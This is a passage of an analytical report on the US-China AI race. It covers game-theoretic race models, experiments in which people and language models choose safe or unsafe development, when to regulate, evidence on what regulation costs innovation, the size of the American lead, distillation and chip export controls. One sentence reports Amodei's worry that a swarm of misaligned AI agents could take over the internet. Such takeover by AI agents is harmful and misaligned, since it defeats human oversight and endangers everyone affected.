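A state moves first when it expects to do better by leading than by following. The expected ruin, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the condition is *V* > *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*], which does not depend on the size of the disaster, *D*. With *π* = 0.8, *I* = 1 and nothing for the follower, a state deploys once the AI is worth more than 1.25. But the leader's expected value is positive only when *V* is above 3.75 if *D* is 10, or above 26.25 if *D* is 100. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and the higher threshold the "suicide region", where a state deploys at an expected loss because it would lose even more by letting its rival go first. This region widens as *D* increases.

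Nuclear deterrence differs in Tan's account because a state that refrains from a first strike survives as long as its enemy also refrains, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. Waiting offers no such protection in his AI race. A state has even more reason to deploy if it thinks its own precautions are better than its rival's. In the same example with *D* = 10, a state that rates its own chance of safety at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 per cent would deploy even an AI worth nothing to it, to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

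The cancellation assumes that if one state holds back, the other deploys anyway, at the same moment and with the same chance of ruin. Tan acknowledges that the race in his model is already under way. He contrasts it with a RAND study in which states choose whether to race at all, and mutual restraint is stable if a disaster would be bad enough. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also wait together while safety improves, and the hazard then matters a great deal. A state choosing between racing and pacing therefore has to judge whether its rival would respond to restraint, which can't be determined from the mathematics. Possible remedies in Tan's model are to make whoever deploys an unsafe AI liable for the harm, or to share the prize so that neither state gains anything by going first, as happens at *S* = 0.5.

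### Experiments with people and language models

Equilibrium analysis assumes that players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They analysed 338 participants, recruited online, in 172 pairs. Their game is in the same family as the one in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), where a team that skips precautions spends less and finishes sooner.

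Each participant ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round, at the same time as their opponent. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediate points, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front then won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. Unlike the loser, it also risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the company had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

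A race of exactly nine rounds gives these expected points per player:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

At 10 per cent, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so racing carries little penalty. At 90 per cent, constant recklessness is ruinous, but a player is tempted to be only slightly less careful than the rival. A player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds against a Safe opponent wins the race at a 10 per cent risk and expects about 99 points.

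Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and neither held. People played Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and those who had taken more risk in an earlier gambling task did not play Unsafe more often. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions, and the clearest was imitation. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

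The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development. After both players chose Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round, but this result was only just statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's opening move. After a player chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a larger lead was associated with slightly higher estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these are associations. They cannot isolate the effect of position because earlier choices determine who is ahead.

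In August 2026 a team that included both researchers ran the game with language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. When a computer sorted the records into eleven patterns of play, all eleven appeared among the people, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

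These rates depend on the prompt, so they do not measure how cautious a model is in general. Telling a model that its company's executive was a risk-taker, instead of a cautious person, raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Models may also play without understanding the game. When Pham and colleagues tested another, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs 17 per cent. They did not report the same test for the seven models, so we do not know how far those models' choices reflected strategy. Using language models instead of people in such studies would cost less, but on this evidence the results would depend on the model and the wording of the prompt.

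Neither experiment shows how states would behave. A setback hurt only the company that caused it, so the games leave out the shared catastrophe central to Gan's and Tan's models. The players could not talk, sign an agreement or call in an inspector, and no government could punish them. Each player was also a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues note that a national decision comes from many people with their own interests, including politicians who face an election long before a race would end.

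The players also saw an exact count of each other's steps. States have nothing comparable, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect rival governments to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. The experimenters also told every participant that there was a race, whereas a government has to work that out for itself. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that raced because it believed China was racing could start the race it feared, much as the United States built missiles after 1960 to close a gap that did not exist.

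## When to write a rule, and what rules cost innovation

Even a government with no rivals has to decide how long to wait before it acts on a technology it does not yet understand. Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open "option value". Some have used the idea to argue for adopting AI slowly, and others for regulating it late.

### Waiting to adopt, or waiting to legislate

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for slow adoption. In their model, each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have already switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but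 each year without one makes it less likely.

A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds *μληK*. Here *μ* is the current belief that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and *K* is what it would lose over all future years by being stuck. If every sector could switch back (*η* = 0), any immediate gain would justify switching. Otherwise the least dangerous sectors should switch first, and the rest should follow as *μ* falls.

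In the model's example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and it would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to abandon it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 40 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 3 per cent. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent, it should take almost 60. The formula implies that after 40 years about 78 per cent of sectors should use the new technology at the slower growth rate, but only 30 per cent at the faster rate. Faster growth makes the possible damage grow faster too, and it reduces the loss from delay because more of the benefit lies in the distant future.

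Private firms would switch too soon because they bear only part of the damage. But the model leaves out much of what worries a state with a lead. It has no foreign rival, and the new technology improves at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it, although in practice customers pay for much of the research. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger just by waiting, whereas the Collingridge dilemma arises because people often learn from use. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, and that nobody knows the true values of their parameters.

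Rinehart (2025) applies the same logic to the law in *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets. He borrows the idea of a real option from finance, where a company's option to invest now or later is valuable because the company may learn more before it commits its money. A legislature has a similar option until it passes a statute. Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI ungoverned in the United States, where he counts more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents, in addition to consumer protection law and the power to recall products.

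His argument depends on bad laws being hard to remove, and there is some evidence that they are. Thierer's *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that 68 per cent of federal regulations had never been updated and 17 per cent had been updated only once. These figures may overstate the problem, because some of those rules may have needed no change.

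Rinehart is least convincing when he says that detection matters more than prevention for extreme dangers, because detecting a danger helps only if someone can still stop it. Thierer, who also favours light regulation, makes an exception for irreversible or catastrophic harms. Lawsuits can also discourage harm without a new statute. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, by the economist Joshua Gans, finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios, but a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

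### A two-period example

A simple calculation shows when each argument holds. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new technology is harmful. In each of two periods, a safe technology brings a benefit of 10 and a harmful one does harm of 40. The government can ban the technology now or wait, and at the end of the first period it learns whether the technology is harmful.

If it waits and the technology is harmful, the country loses 40 in the first period. A share *h* of the harm continues in the second, even after a ban. If the government bans a safe technology, the country gives up 10 in the first period and a share *k* of that in the second, because the law takes time to repeal. The expected losses are

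- waiting: 0.2 × 40 × (1 + *h*) = 8(1 + *h*)
- banning now: 0.8 × 10 × (1 + *k*) = 8(1 + *k*).

| Harm that persists (*h*) | Ban that persists (*k*) | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from banning now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 15.2 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 12 | 12 |
| 20% | 90% | 9.6 | 15.2 |

With these numbers, the government should avoid whichever mistake is harder to undo. But irreversibility decides the choice only when the two mistakes have similar immediate stakes. If existing law already prevented half the damage, a harmful technology would cause a loss of 20, and waiting would never be worse than a ban. If a harmful technology caused a loss of 100, a ban would always be better.

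A lost lead raises *k*, just as a lingering law does. If a rival overtakes the country during the ban, repeal does not restore the country's position, so *k* is high even if the legislature can repeal the law in a day. The example also assumes that the government learns the truth under a ban. If it could learn only from use, it would have to continue the ban without knowing the truth, and a limited trial might be better than either choice.

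### What regulation cost French firms

Economists have tried to measure the cost of a rule, which is taken as given in these arguments. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023), one of the most careful attempts, examines French labour law, which becomes much stricter when a company reaches 50 workers. The company must then set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. The study followed 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007 that had between 10 and 100 workers when the data began.

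The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size but drops among firms with just under 50 workers, possibly because they avoid inventions that would make them grow past the limit. To test this explanation, Aghion and colleagues looked at sudden increases in foreign demand for the goods that 20,640 manufacturers exported. Higher demand usually led to more patents, but the increase was much smaller among firms with 45 to 49 workers. They used these patterns and a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent.

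The drop below the threshold is direct evidence, while the 5.7 per cent estimate depends on the model. Only small improvements suffered, not radical inventions. A firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway has reason to aim for a radical invention. The sample left out the largest French companies, and labour law differs from a rule on what an AI model may do.

### Europe's data protection law

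The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, is a closer comparison because it restricts how companies use personal data. The most dramatic estimate of its effects comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47 per cent. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much, so some of the missing apps would probably have found users. Janßen and colleagues also used a model of supply and demand to estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

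A response from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes much of the drop to Google. In December 2017 Google announced that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and it then carried out its first large-scale removal of outdated apps. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day, eight weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which the law also covered, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, roughly continuing an earlier decline. The original study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of Google's purge from that of the law. But the law did have some effect. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

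Studies of venture capital do have a comparison group. They use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a place without the new rule from the change in the place with it. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) used this method and found that deals in Europe became fewer and smaller relative to those in the United States and elsewhere, especially for young companies that work with data. A press release on PR Newswire put the falls at 26 per cent in the monthly number of deals and 34 per cent in the average amount raised.

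*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines which investors pulled back. In data from 2014 to 2019, European deals led by American investors fell by 21 per cent relative to deals in American companies. Those led by European investors fell by 13 per cent, which was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by Europeans, which offset part of the loss.

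Given the timing, the law plausibly had an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain. If investors moved money from Europe to the United States, subtracting one region's change from the other's counts that money twice, as a European loss and an American gain. The data also stop in 2019, when companies were still working out what the law required. Two of the four economists had support from an organisation called Data Catalyst.

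### Rules that prompt innovation

The Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, holds that well-designed regulation can stimulate innovation. In its weak version, a rule prompts firms to invent ways of complying, and in its strong version, those inventions are also worth more than the cost of complying. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) reports that earlier research gives the weak version some support and that the strong version remains disputed.

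They tested the idea on 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office, comparing European and American growth before and after three sets of EU rules. They also counted only patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, which they treated as a sign of quality.

| Field and rule | All patents: EU | All patents: US | "High-quality" patents: EU | "High-quality" patents: US |
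|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy technology (GDPR, 2018) | +23% | +47% | +71% | +44% |
| Green technology (Green Deal, 2019) | +20% | +3% | +21% | +8% |
| Core AI (AI Act, proposed 2021) | +98% | +79% | +127% | +105% |

Europe fell behind only in the count of all privacy patents. In a separate analysis of 33 countries, differences in regulation explained about 2 per cent of the gap between European and American spending on research and development. Public research funding, industrial structure and fragmented capital markets explained far more.

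This is good evidence against the claim that the EU's rules caused European invention to collapse, and weaker evidence that they helped. The quality filter may favour Europe, where it is easier to assemble a team from three countries. Subsidies accompanied the Green Deal and the AI Act. The AI comparison also covers only one year after the "shock", 2021, when the Act was only a proposal, so it cannot measure the cost of compliance. When Tomić and Dragičević compared Europe with a weighted mix of other countries, none of the three effects was statistically significant. The 2 per cent figure comes from a general index of product-market regulation, which does not measure digital rules specifically.

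Clear rules can also attract investors. Santos, Martins and Soares (2026) compared European cryptocurrency companies with similar firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore from 2021 to mid-2025. They found that new EU rules for the industry raised venture funding by 7 to 9 per cent, with all the gain going to mature companies and no significant change for young ones. Hong Kong introduced its own licensing rules in 2023, so the comparison is imperfect. The finding fits the argument in Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, though Brookings also accepts that the GDPR probably harmed innovation. It notes that some firms turned from radical products to incremental ones after the GDPR. This is the opposite of the French result, so the type of invention that suffers evidently depends on the rule.

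There is still little direct evidence on the effects of AI rules. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a 2025 survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60 per cent had not. The survey relied on developers' accounts of their own burdens, and the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply. Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was a better test of how rules affect the use of AI. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that Italian financial analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. These findings show harm to people who use AI, but they provide little evidence about the speed of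 the laboratories that build it.

### Why these costs are not months of a lead

There is no good reason to apply the French figure of 5.7 per cent to the leading laboratories. A few very large companies build frontier models, and the French study left out firms of that size. A compliance office that would ruin a start-up would cost these companies a tiny share of what they spend on computing. If a rule did slow them by 5.7 per cent and did not slow the follower, their lead would shrink by about 0.7 months a year.

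The outcomes also differ, because the studies count apps, deals and patents across thousands of firms, while a national lead depends on how soon the best laboratory reaches a given capability. A country could lose many small companies without delaying its best model, or keep them all and lose months because one rule stopped its leading laboratory from training a model.

Comparisons between Europe and the United States are also flawed because the GDPR applies to any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based. A rule on sales can therefore burden a foreign rival as much as a domestic firm. None of these studies measured the effects of a rule governing research, the kind most likely to erase a lead.

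The small-firm results may still matter in the long run, because if fewer start-ups survive, a country may lack the company that would have led ten years later. Nobody has measured this for AI. The studies are more useful for deciding whom a rule should cover. New York's RAISE Act, enacted in December 2025, requires large developers to have a safety framework for their frontier models and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). This spares small companies, but the French evidence suggests that some developers will try to stay just below any limit.

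### Rules that can change

Soft law means standards, codes and pledges that no court enforces directly. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant argues for it because organisations can write it quickly, revise it easily and apply it across borders. He recalls people insisting fifteen years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet by 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it. Soft law can also be enforced indirectly. Leading journals refuse to publish stem-cell research that breaks agreed standards, so scientists follow them. Courts may treat an established code as the standard of care when someone sues, and insurers may refuse to cover companies that ignore it.

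Marchant and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure compliance. Marchant concedes that codes work best when companies gain from following them, for instance by making their products work together, and that following AI guidelines often means giving up profit. Pacing would mean giving up a great deal of profit, so soft law is better suited to reporting formats and test methods than to limits on speed.

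A sunset clause makes a statute expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. In the two-period example, a clause that took effect after the first period would reduce *k* to zero, so acting early would cost 8 however slow the legislature was to repeal laws. Waiting would then be worse if any of the harm persisted. But companies cannot plan around a rule that may expire, and a deadlocked legislature could let a good rule lapse while the danger was growing. A sunset clause also cannot restore a lead that the country lost while the rule was in force.

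Regulatory sandboxes let companies try out a technology under supervision before the full rules apply. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith face no fines under the Act during testing, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) explains. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) repeats a report that the British financial regulator's sandbox cut the time firms needed for authorisation by 40 per cent, and that firms completing it raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The investment figure is weak evidence, since the regulator chose who took part and promising firms would have raised more anyway. Governments may also compete to be lenient. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that countries open sandboxes early partly to attract AI businesses.

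Acemoglu and Lensman also use the word "sandbox", but for a stricter policy that allows a technology immediately in sectors where it could do little damage and bans it elsewhere until a set date. They prove that some version of this policy is always better than leaving firms alone, provided that firms bear less than the full damage. A regulator would need to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, but could still do some good if it got the details wrong.

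A rule can also take effect when a model reaches a measured capability, such as finding serious flaws in software without help. Companies bear little cost until then, and the legislature can decide how to respond before it knows when that will happen. Suppose that in the two-period example a test catches three-quarters of harmful technologies before they do damage and wrongly flags a tenth of safe ones as harmful. With *h* at 90 per cent and *k* at 20 per cent, the expected loss falls to about 4.8, half the loss from banning now.

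The benefit depends on a good test and someone competent to run it. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments build that expertise now to keep their options open. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) proposes that government and industry set the standards together and that a market of private auditors check compliance. A joint body could revise a test faster than a legislature could, but companies would be helping to write the test that decides when they must slow down. An Illinois law requires third-party audits of frontier developers from 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. An annual audit would still be too slow for a capability trigger if models improved greatly between audits, and a test that companies run only before public release would miss models they were already using internally.

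## How large the American lead is and how much delay it allows

In late 2026 the best American AI models were about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the United States had at least nine times as much computing power as China. These two figures suggest very different estimates of how long the country could slow down without losing its lead.

### The gap between models

Analysts measure the lag by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four months to fourteen. The method causes some of that variation, since the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then drops suddenly. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing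 the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025, but on this index they did not.

Release dates understate the lead. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The article adds roughly two months to account for this, which would make the lead about nine months.

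Another popular figure puts the American lead at only 2.7 per cent. Qi (2026) cites it from Stanford University's AI Index in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, gives the March 2026 scores as 1,503 points for the top American model and 1,464 for the top Chinese one. Arena rates models much as chess federations rate players, and a 39-point gap means that voters prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. The 2.7 per cent figure depends on where the scale starts, so nobody can convert it into months. Votes may also miss differences on harder work. American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from July 2026, was well below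 the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

Politicians' and executives' estimates of the American lead range from none to a year and a half. In September 2026 President Trump said "I would say a year", according to ABP Live's *‘AI Could Kill Us...’*. Fakti.bg's *US and China enter new phase of AI battle* reports that he later said between a year and a year and a half. He did not explain how he reached either figure. In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said six months, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment estimated that a Chinese company matches each new American model in six to 18 months. PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* reports both estimates. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, has said that China is "nanoseconds" behind.

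According to *AI slow down* (Kumari 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he also worries that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, the danger could arrive about as soon as China could catch up.

### Chips, data centres and users

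The gap in hardware is wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts this at 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The researchers measured Horinger's cooling equipment in satellite photographs, worked out how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate how much electricity the site could use. They estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, they checked the result against the site's substation and backup generators.

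By Epoch AI's count, the world's largest AI site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. Horinger reached that size in August 2026, so on this measure it was two years behind.

Counting all the chips in a country is much harder. In April 2026 two researchers separately estimated China's total for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and both got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. One added up the chips that China had made, bought, smuggled or rented. The other started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and assumed that 20 per cent of the country's chips are running at any time. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because assuming 10 per cent would double the second estimate. In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Some of the increase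 must be real growth, but nobody can say how much.

The American advantage also depends on which chips an analyst counts. Parrack (2026) estimates it in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* at 9 to 1 between the two countries and about 3.5 to 1 between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. The Institute for Progress compares the compute available to the top laboratories in each country and gets 16 to 1. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, gives about 50 to 1 for new production. That ratio is much higher because most of the computing power Chinese companies use comes from American chips.

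China does best on adoption. Chinese open models, which anyone can download and adapt, made up 41 per cent of 2025 downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. American models had a smaller share. But a download may never lead to regular use, and free models earn little. China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

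### Why the lead in chips does not carry over

A laboratory has to multiply its compute to make each further step in capability, so a country can have far more chips than its rival and be only about a year ahead. The Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, or about 3.25 months per doubling.

The think tank estimates that Chinese laboratories recover 6.5 of those 13 months through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers and, where possible, the reasoning. The 6.5 months equal two doublings, the same as having four times as many chips. The estimate is far from precise because it relies heavily on DeepSeek's published experiments with distilling its own R1 model.

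Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese companies had exchanged about 16 million messages with its Claude models in this way, about 13 million of them from MiniMax. In September it accused Alibaba of 151 million exchanges in three months. Interconnected had argued that independent Chinese laboratories distil because they lack data, while laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from their other businesses. The accusation against Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, suggests that the two groups differ less than it seemed.

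A follower has other ways to save effort. It can buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of what the leader paid a few months earlier, and it can read about methods the leader has shown to work. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, and expects these savings to bring the total benefit to somewhat more than 6.5 months.

The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to stop distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects them to find ways around the defences. Programming is particularly hard to protect because customers have to see the code a model writes and most of the commands it runs, and a rival can check that code automatically before training on it.

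The Chinese government rejects the accusation of malicious copying. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) correctly calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. American companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and the dispute is about using it on another company's models without permission. For measuring the lead, it matters only that a follower can copy a model in months but needs years to build a chip industry.

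### How long a delay the lead allows

If China keeps its pace, each extra month the United States gains for safety work and rule-writing by slowing down shortens its lead by a month. Acting alone, it can therefore gain no more time than the length of its lead, however it spreads the slowdown. With a nine-month lead, it could work at half speed for 18 months before China caught up, which would give it nine extra months.

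Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but the American lead in models is shorter than that by any common measure. He also wants tighter controls on chips and better security, which he believes could widen the lead over the next three to five years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks a safe slowdown would take many years and therefore probably requires an agreement with China.

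Shorter delays fit within the lead. The next table compares a six-week delay and waiting periods of 60 and 90 days with leads of 6 and 12 months. The last two columns assume every new model takes four months of work and all work stops during the wait. With a wait of *w* months, a laboratory loses 12*w*/(4 + *w*) months a year.

| Delay | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead | Months lost per year if repeated for every model | Time until a 6-month lead is gone |
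|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 23% | 12% | 3.1 | 23 months |
| 60 days | 33% | 16% | 4.0 | 18 months |
| 90 days | 49% | 25% | 5.1 | 14 months |

The simple percentages overstate how much of the lead is lost if other work continues. A laboratory that keeps up 80 per cent of its research during a 90-day wait loses about 0.6 months, or 10 per cent of a six-month lead instead of 49 per cent. If the wait applies only to public release, research need not slow. The delays from repeated release waits do not add up, because each wait overlaps with work on the next model. Customers get every model 90 days late, but the laboratory's own capability is unchanged.

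Releasing American models later may also slow China. ChinaTalk reasons that if copying gains China about six months and American laboratories hold their models back for six months longer, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from. The delay slows them only if they depend on public access. Parrack warns that if China can steal a finished model or the methods behind it, it could erase much of the lead overnight, and he thinks American laboratories are not on track to keep out a determined government.

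The loss is larger than the shares indicate when delays repeat and work stops each time, as the right-hand columns show. Stopping only internal use of a new model could cause nearly as large a loss, because AI now does much of the work of building its successor. With recursive self-improvement, the loss could also compound.

Parrack also questions the assumption that the laboratories would otherwise run at full speed. By his account, OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A planned six-week delay loses no time overall if it prevents a six-week emergency. But nobody has shown that a slower schedule would have prevented those failures.

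A state could instead slow down by using less of its advantage in chips. If American laboratories halved the compute they use to develop new models, the 16-to-1 advantage would fall to 8 to 1, and the lead would eventually shrink by about 3.25 months if nothing else changed. That is close to the loss from one complete 90-day stop, and the laboratories could use the freed half of the compute for safety research or for customers.

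Parrack makes a similar argument about research speed. He estimates that having 3.5 times a rival's compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of 3.5. An American laboratory could then match its Chinese counterpart's research with about 29 per cent of its own compute and use much of the rest for safety and security. But a compute advantage speeds up research only while the laboratory uses it for research. China might also pool its chips in one national project while American companies kept theirs separate. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes such pooling as difficult because Chinese companies compete fiercely with one another.

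### Whether export controls buy time

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Like the computer limits of the 1990s, the rules rely on performance thresholds.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The government restricts chips above set limits on calculation and data-transfer speed, and the equipment to make advanced chips |
| October 2023 | It rewrites the limits to cover chips that Nvidia had slowed down just enough to keep selling in China |
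| December 2024 | It adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need |
| April to July 2025 | It requires licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, then lets sales resume |
| January 2026 | It agrees to consider licences for the much stronger H200 and comparable chips |

As of December 2026, Nvidia still could not sell its best chips to China. Companies may export the less advanced H200 only if they show that American buyers will not face a shortage and the chips pass independent tests in the United States. Chinese buyers must also adopt procedures for complying with the export rules. Few H200s have reached China, because Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying them to protect the country's own chip industry.

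Companies can get around the rules in several ways. Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that fell just below the limits. One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, some under a false brand name. The largest route is legal. Chinese companies rent the best chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on rented servers, and planned to fly home with the result.

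Enforcement can greatly reduce shipments. After Washington threatened to restrict chip sales to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. That figure does not measure how many buyers found another supplier or rented chips instead.

The value of 3.25 months per doubling allows a rough estimate of how much a stricter rule would extend the American lead. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented foreign chips provide 1 million of China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Without them, China would fall about 1.1 months further behind. The institute expects rented capacity to reach 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027, when losing it would set China back about 1.8 months. Closing the largest loophole would therefore allow roughly one six-week delay. This assumes that the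 loss affects all Chinese developers equally and that they cannot replace the chips.

So far, Chinese companies would struggle to replace American chips with domestic ones. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate that only 26 per cent of the advanced chips from SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, are usable, against 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC. China also cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory, and only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory. Epoch AI adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and it expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

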